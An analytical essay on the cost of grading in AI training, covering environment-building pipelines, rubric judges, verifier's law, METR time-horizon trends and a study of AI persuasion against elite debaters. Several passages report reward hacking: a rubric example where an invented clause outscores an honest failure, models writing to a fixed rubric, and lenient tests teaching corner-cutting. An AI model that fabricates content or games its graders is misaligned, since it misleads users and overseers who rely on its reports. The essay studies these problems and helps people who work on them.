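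Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoEnv* that generating an environment cost $4.12 on average. But these environments are small text-based worlds, with about six possible actions and 470 lines of code each. In some, the rules contradict the usual meaning of words, so poison might restore health and water might reduce it. The researchers built them mainly to study how well learning methods carry over between different worlds.

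Checking a small world is also easier than checking a repair. Zhang and colleagues ran each world to see whether it crashed, checked that its levels had reachable goals, and had a strong and a weak model play it. If the weak model consistently scored higher, they treated the scoring as unreliable and discarded the world. Of 100 themes, 65 passed every check. If $4.12 is the average over all 100, each usable world cost about $6.34.

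More complex environments take more work to build, even for AI systems. *RSI-Forge* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns research papers into environments. The median accepted environment took 170 million tokens of model work, and 79% of the 180 in the main run needed repairs during the process.

| Pipeline | Product | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Small text world | $4.12 |
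| Fu, Wu and colleagues | Software repair that passes the automatic checks | $19.66 |
| Fu, Wu and colleagues | Software repair of suitable difficulty, with successful attempts | about $163 |
| *RSI-Forge* | Research task based on a paper | about $170, at an assumed $1 per million tokens |

Hanchung Lee argues more convincingly that the quality of the grader is now the bottleneck. The cheapest pipelines rely on a check that already exists or is simple to write. For example, a software project comes with tests, and the designer of a small game decides what counts as winning.

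### Rubrics for work without an answer key

A memo or a research report has no test suite, so labs often have a model score it against a rubric. This costs much less than an expert's review, but it shares some of the weakness of quick human approval, because the model may reward work that merely looks right. Suppose the task is a memo on a shipping company's maximum liability, and the rubric gives 20% for each of five things: the correct figure, the clause that sets it, an explanation of the calculation, a list of assumptions and a clear summary. One attempt fails to find the clause and says so, and it scores 40% for its assumptions and summary. Another invents a clause, calculates a wrong figure from it and explains the calculation clearly. It scores at least 60% for its explanation, assumptions and summary, and 100% if the judge believes the clause and the figure, so training on these scores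 would make the model more likely to invent clauses.

A judge given the correct figure and clause would detect the invention, but the invented memo would still score 60%, against 40% for the honest one. The laboratory could instead give zero credit to any memo with a wrong figure. That would remove the advantage of inventing one, but it would also make the reward sparse again, and an honest failure would score no higher than a dishonest one.

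Some rubric criteria therefore resist this problem better than others. A judge can apply "States that the limit is $40 million" like a small answer key, but has to form an opinion to apply "Makes a convincing case", much as a rater does in a preference comparison. Hanchung Lee recommends using programmatic checks wherever possible and model judges only when there is no alternative.

Hanchung Lee also warns that models learn to write for a fixed rubric instead of solving the problem. One remedy, used in the research system DR Tulu, is to revise the rubric as the model changes. This makes the rubric harder to exploit, but whoever revises it has to notice an exploit before correcting for it. DeepSeek's researchers saw the same general problem and concluded that rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training goes on.

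### A few costly tasks or many cheap ones

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize sells training tasks, predicted that within about a year laboratories would favour quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task, because poor tasks waste expensive computing. They expected laboratories to shift from procedurally generated tasks and large groups of low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months learning a subject.

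How much a laboratory should pay for quality depends partly on how much computing it spends on each task:

computing wasted per task = share of tasks that are broken × computing per task

If 30% of tasks are broken and each task uses $2,400 of computing, the average waste is $720 per task. A laboratory could pay up to that much more per task for tasks certain to work. In the office-software training by Wang and colleagues, computing cost about $17 per task, so the same share of broken tasks would waste only about $5 per task. The $2,400 estimate also assumes 64 attempts per run, a figure Erdil and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16.

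Besides the wasted computing, a model can learn to cut corners from a lenient test, and that damage could justify a higher price even when computing is cheap.

The prices Barber and Denain's interviewees reported were mostly lower than Erdil and colleagues had predicted, but the interviews came out about six months before the end of the year the prediction covered. The interviewees did agree that quality matters. They named resistance to reward hacking as the most important requirement, and one founder called maintaining quality while scaling the "number one bottleneck".

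When Fu, Wu and colleagues trained models for longer on OpenSWE, which was built by an automatic pipeline, scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, with no sign of levelling off. This means each doubling of training adds about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much training as the last.

Yu and colleagues got good results from far fewer examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate 800 solutions to simple tasks, then used reinforcement learning on 2,154 harder ones. Toucan, a 7-billion-parameter model in their comparison, had trained on 119,300 examples, and Agent-World on 3,000:

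| Benchmark | Before training | After training on CrossEnv | Toucan | Agent-World, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping plans with many constraints | 1.7 | 10.8 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Coordinating several services | 7.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| General assistant tasks | 14.4 | 23.6 | 21.5 | 20.5 |

The number of examples clearly doesn't determine the result. But the models differ in more than their training data, and Yu and colleagues trained their own version of Agent-World because its developers hadn't released the code. All the scores are also low compared with those of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 70.0, 47.0 and 77.9 on the same benchmarks.

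These results support part of each position. OpenSWE's builders also put a high value on quality, spending 39% of their budget on trying out and selecting tasks and keeping only a fifth of the tasks they had built. But they achieved that quality with automatic checks and repeated attempts, without paying an expert for every task. Erdil and colleagues were right that careless tasks are poor value, but the 2026 results don't support their expectation that careful tasks must be made by hand.

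Neither paper compares machine-made tasks with handmade ones. With $500,000, a laboratory could buy 250 tasks at $2,000 each or about 3,000 at OpenSWE's $163. The fairest test would be to train the same model on each set separately and compare the results on tasks in neither set.

Handmade tasks probably have the biggest advantage where current models nearly always fail. Yu and colleagues kept a task only if an agent solved it at least twice in five attempts. A task that the agent solves 5% of the time has about a 2% chance of passing this filter, though practitioners consider such tasks usable for training. For harder tasks, a person may have to write a solution to prove that the task is possible. Machine-made tasks are better value when an existing model already succeeds fairly often and the smaller model being trained can learn from it.

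### Work that still has no cheap check

Good design is difficult to check even in software, where a repair can pass every test and still be badly engineered. A program can measure a few signs of bad design, such as duplicated code, but a model can remove those signs without improving the design. Similarly, GLM-5's developers built a slide-making environment that displays each slide and checks its layout, which can catch text that runs off the page but not a wrong argument.

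Writing has no reliable automatic score either. For such tasks, DeepSeek had people create examples for the model to imitate and ran only a few hundred reinforcement learning updates.

Projects that last for weeks also delay feedback. Erdil and colleagues expect future tasks to include running a simulated online shop and debugging a large system under realistic load. A simulation can speed up customers' orders, but it can't speed up the model's own work in the same way. If every attempt took three weeks and each update waited for the results, a laboratory could make only about 17 updates a year. Some faults also appear long after a project ends, for example when another programmer finds that a small change to the code means rewriting half of it.

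## Whether grading cost explains why persuasion came first

If models became persuasive before they became dependable at long tasks because short replies are cheaper to grade, skills should generally improve in the order in which they became cheap to check. Progress on long tasks should speed up once laboratories have cheap ways to check them, and models should argue poorly until people have graded their replies. The evidence fits the prediction about long tasks best and the one about persuasion worst.

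### Verifier's law

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in moments, for example, but an essay may take longer to fact-check than to write. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to check.

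Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check. Applied to the kinds of grading discussed so far, they give a surprising result:

| Wei's condition | Software repair with tests | Preference comparison | Belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | Yes, if the tests are sound | Two raters agree about 70% of the time | The listener's answer settles the score |
| A check takes seconds | Often | No, but a reward model's score does | No, it takes a whole conversation |
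| Many checks can run at once | Yes | With enough raters | With enough listeners |
| The score closely tracks quality | Yes, if the tests are sound | Only partly | Very noisy |
| Scores rank many attempts | Only with partial credit | Yes, through a reward model | Yes |

A repair with good tests meets Wei's conditions at least as well as an argument does under either way of grading it, so verifier's law gives no reason to expect persuasion to come first. The conditions cover the work of preparing and running a check, but not the resources needed to make the attempt.

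Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025, and his does include this cost. He says that a model can practise a task if the environment lets it start again, allows many attempts and rewards each one automatically. A two-hour repair allows relatively few attempts, even with perfect tests. Karpathy lists mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos among the things that progress quickly. Viewing time is a human reaction that software records, so a listener's change of opinion could also count as verifiable, although each attempt takes up the listener's time.

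Several cases fit the law well. Wei points to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It can search for the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size, a problem that meets all five conditions. DeepSeek's large gain in competition mathematics, which came from automatic scores, also fits well.

In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an edited transcript of a later talk, Karpathy says that models write code that works but is often bloated, repetitive and awkwardly organised. He suspects that training included no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. Comparing function and style within a single skill holds a lot constant, because the same model with the same pretraining produced both, but the comparison rests on one programmer's impression.

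Other cases don't fit. A one-line program can count the letters in "strawberry", yet models were known for getting the answer wrong until developers fixed the problem. Chess has always had an automatic check, but Karpathy says the big improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came after OpenAI added a lot of chess data to pretraining. He therefore thinks that progress depends on whether "labs care" as well as on whether a task is verifiable. This makes his account more realistic but harder to refute, since one can always say that nobody worked on a checkable skill that lags.

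Wei's main evidence is that most of AI's popular benchmarks were easy to check and that models have since solved them. But he also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would have difficulty becoming popular. These benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so they can't show whether models improved more slowly on those.

Persuasion is the most awkward case for verifier's law, because arguments can't be checked against a correct answer, yet models learned to argue early. Karpathy's explanation is that models have to learn skills that can't be checked through imitation or generalisation. Imitation fits persuasion, since pretraining text contains many arguments. Records of someone working through a 400-step software repair, including the mistakes, are much rarer. Verifier's law is more plausible as a claim about what reinforcement learning can add to a model than about what the model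 can already do.

### Progress on long tasks since 2024

METR's 50% time horizon offers a way to test the prediction about long tasks. METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and fits a curve to the passes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that the horizon refers to human working time, not how long a model can work by itself. A model may finish in minutes a task that takes a person four hours.

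METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, includes these estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
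| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The horizon grew about 91-fold in 32 months. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. An extra term had made them too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). A 20% cut would leave Claude Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, still 73 times GPT-4's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction.

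The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate p, including more dependable ones:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, the length of task it could complete four times out of five, was a little over an hour. If it was 70 minutes, the curve gives a 95% horizon of about five minutes. These figures are rough, because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. METR also found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizon, though it would still be under three hours.

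The timing fits the grading explanation well. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of only five or six minutes, hardly longer than GPT-4's. Over the next 18 months, as labs began training on verifiable rewards, the horizon doubled almost six times. Karpathy says in a review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that such training became a major new stage of model development in 2025. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days for models released since 2024.

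Much of the growth would probably have happened anyway. Doubling every 196 days, GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon would have reached about 114 minutes by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The measured horizon was 2.8 times as long, or about 2.2 times after a 20% cut. On this estimate, the older trend explains all but a factor of two to three of the 91-fold increase. That factor may be larger, because the 196-day figure already includes some of the faster growth.

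### Larger models and more compute

The older trend may have come mostly from spending more on computing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that computing and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that finding better algorithms depends on compute for experiments. It follows that

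growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If the growth of compute halves, so does the growth of the horizon. The equation has no separate term for better rewards, but it doesn't rule them out either. A better way to reward long attempts would count as an improvement in algorithms that the laboratory had bought with experimental compute.

To test part of this theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each family's developers used nearly the same methods at every size, so differences in rewards couldn't explain much. Horizons rose steadily with compute over about four orders of magnitude. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute.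 The researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and don't consider two families decisive. Still, if larger models can do longer tasks without a change in rewards, a rising horizon alone is weak evidence that rewards improved.

The acceleration since 2024 is better evidence. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons went from growing about threefold a year to about tenfold, although companies' computing costs rose no faster than before. The post suggests that laboratories got the extra progress by scaling up reinforcement learning while it was still a small share of their computing. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that share has become large. Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act on their own was more likely to raise the growth rate than to bring a one-time boost.

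Several other things changed at the same time, though. Models began to write much more reasoning before each action, which improves results but makes each use more expensive. The forum post also notes Epoch AI's index of general capabilities started rising about twice as fast in early 2024, some months before OpenAI released o1. That is slightly too early for verifiable rewards to be the whole cause, although so few models came out in those months that nobody can date the change precisely.

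Some of the fall in grading cost was itself a result of better models. By 2026, models were installing software, writing tests and looking for gaps in graders, which made checks cheaper.

Another limitation is that METR's tasks are mostly in software and research, where laboratories have the most ways to check work and the most interest in improving. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 only 14 tasks fell in the range from one to four hours. Their topics were public, so a laboratory could have trained its models on similar work, perhaps without meaning to improve its METR score.

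One result in METR's data suggests that the type of check matters. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks where the goal is usually to get the best possible value of some measure. On four of those tasks, success rates rose from between 0% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. When METR left out all its public tasks, which include RE-Bench, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The RE-Bench gains fit verifier's law, under which performance should improve quickly on tasks with a continuous score, but METR thinks the result may simply show how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

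A fairer test would compare the same models on two sets of tasks that take people equally long, one with cheap automatic checks and one that only experts can judge. If cheap checks caused the acceleration, the performance gap between the two sets should have widened after 2024. METR's series can't show this because it includes no comparison tasks without cheap checks.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

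In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with people who had strong reasons to argue well. The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. The researchers used general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and didn't train any of them to persuade. In the three experiments on political opinions, they instructed the models to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in their earlier research.

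Listeners didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The researchers again measured each effect against a control group.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 tournament conversations each | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
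| 56 elite debaters | Choice of topics and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. The best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000, except among the 132 online workers, who could win only a £10 bonus. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among listeners who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with people, depending on the group.

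The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. Their effect on listeners' opinions rose by only one point, which could be chance.

Slowing the AI down worked much better. The researchers limited it to about the debaters' average message length and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

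The limit also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation closely predicted persuasive effect, with an R² of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, with an R² of 0.75. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The increase from coaching implies that debaters went from about three claims per conversation to fewer than five, so the slowed AI made over twice as many as they did but was no more persuasive.

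In the fourth experiment, AI competed with 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. Listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in political opinions didn't last. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations either.

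### What is left for training to explain

The AI's lead over the coached debaters depended on speed and length. A model can begin a 294-word reply in under a second because of the computers it runs on, not because of grading. The chat system may have exaggerated this advantage, because it stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

Training must still account for how a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt could match coached elite debaters at human speed. The model needs a large store of facts, which it gets mainly from pretraining, and it needs to follow an instruction to use them. Post-training improves instruction following, whether through imitation or human grades. Preference training may also have taught models to write long replies full of information, since reward models tend to score longer replies higher. But the prompt also asked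 for information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this habit from that of the instruction.

The results provide some evidence that the qualities people approve of also change their opinions. When the researchers slowed the AI, listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Listeners were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A hurried rater has the same weakness, so training on approval could plausibly make a model more persuasive even though nobody measured belief change during training.

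However, the evidence counts against the prediction that models would argue poorly without human grades. Earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues found strong persuasive effects in models that had no direct preference training. Human grades may still add something to a skill that comes mostly from pretraining.

Whether persuasion came first also depends on the standard. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that systems such as GPT-4 could match or beat ordinary online workers at persuasion. Persuasion was far ahead by that standard, since GPT-4's horizon on METR's tasks was 3.5 minutes. The evidence that AI could beat elite debaters dates from late 2025, when the best models were already completing tasks several hours long about half the time. The gap is largest if persuasion only has to match ordinary human ability but long tasks must be completed with high reliability.

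### Early web agents and WebGPT

Two early projects tested the connection between grading and ability more directly. In 2017, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues released World of Bits, a platform for training agents to use the web. It included about 100 small tasks, such as clicking a particular button or filling in a form. The tasks took seconds and could restart at once, and a program scored every attempt, so they met all the conditions that Karpathy would list eight years later. The agents still did much worse than people. Their neural networks were small and hadn't learned language or general knowledge from pretraining.

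This is a serious problem for any claim that cheap checks are enough. A defender of the grading explanation can reply that what matters is the cost per success, since a model learns little from attempts that all fail. If an attempt costs a tenth of a cent but only one in 100,000 succeeds, each success costs $100. A weak starting model can therefore make training expensive even when grading is free. This reply works, but a defender who makes it must also accept that pretraining determines when a cheap check becomes useful.

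WebGPT, which OpenAI described in December 2021, raises the opposite problem. OpenAI gave a version of GPT-3 a text-based web browser and had it search for information, collect quotations and write an answer. It first trained the model to imitate people using the browser, then trained a reward model on human comparisons of the model's answers. In the best system, the model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. People preferred these answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. So human comparisons could improve a model that used tools and took many steps, years before most laboratories built large collections of environments.

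WebGPT's raters judged only a short answer and the quotations included to make it easier to check. They didn't have to follow every search or repeat the research. WebGPT shows that human grading can stay fairly cheap when long work ends in something short that a person can check. A software repair may also end in a short change to the code, but a reader can't easily see whether the change will break another part of the program. WebGPT is therefore consistent with the cost explanation if grading cost depends on what the rater has to inspect, not on how many steps the model took.

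### The demand for chatbots

Laboratories may also have bought human comparisons because they wanted to sell chatbots, and might have done so even at a much higher price. A chatbot that ignores questions or continues them with unrelated text is hard to sell, and preference training was a good way to fix that. Their later spending also fits this explanation, since they bought environments at hundreds or thousands of dollars per task once customers were paying for coding agents. Karpathy similarly said in his 2026 talk that laboratories create more environments for economically valuable work, such as code.

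Demand explains why laboratories chose chat and then code, but it doesn't easily explain the delay between them. A dependable software engineer would have been valuable in 2022 too. Part of the reason laboratories didn't train one then is that models rarely finished long repairs, so the available money would have bought very few successful attempts. The same money bought hundreds of thousands of useful comparisons for chat. How much training a laboratory got for its money depended on prices and on the model's starting ability.

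Demand is also a weak explanation for why persuasion came first. Laboratories were selling help with questions, writing and code, and their models seem to have become persuasive as a by-product.

### Causes of timing and causes of ability

Cheap grading could be a cause of ability, meaning a model wouldn't have the skill without it, or only a cause of timing, meaning it makes the skill arrive earlier or later. Imagining different grading prices helps to separate the two.

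If every human comparison had cost $1,000 since 2020, laboratories would have bought far fewer, and useful chatbots would probably have reached the public later. But pretraining would still have taught models facts and arguments, and developers could have used imitation to train them to converse, so persuasive models would probably still exist. This suggests that cheap grading affected when people met persuasive chatbots more than whether models could persuade.

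Even if perfect graders for software repairs had been free since 2017, the agents of that year would have gained almost nothing from them, for the same reason that World of Bits didn't produce capable web agents. Free graders would have started to help once pretrained models could complete some repairs, perhaps in 2023 or 2024. They might have brought the acceleration forward by a year or two, but nobody has tested this.

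METR's estimates can be used to make a rough guess at how much time cheap checks saved. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was two to three times as long as the older trend from GPT-4 would imply, a gain equal to seven to ten months of progress at the old pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gets about two years because it compares the fast and slow growth rates over 2024 and 2025, which leaves out the slow period after GPT-4. Both figures depend on the assumption that the faster growth came from a new source of progress, and better rewards are only one possible source.

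GPT-4 could argue about as well as an ordinary person in 2023. Three years later, Opus 4.6 still failed one in five tasks that would take a person an hour or two. If cheaper checks would have saved between seven months and two years, having them earlier might have closed part of this gap, but at least a year would remain.
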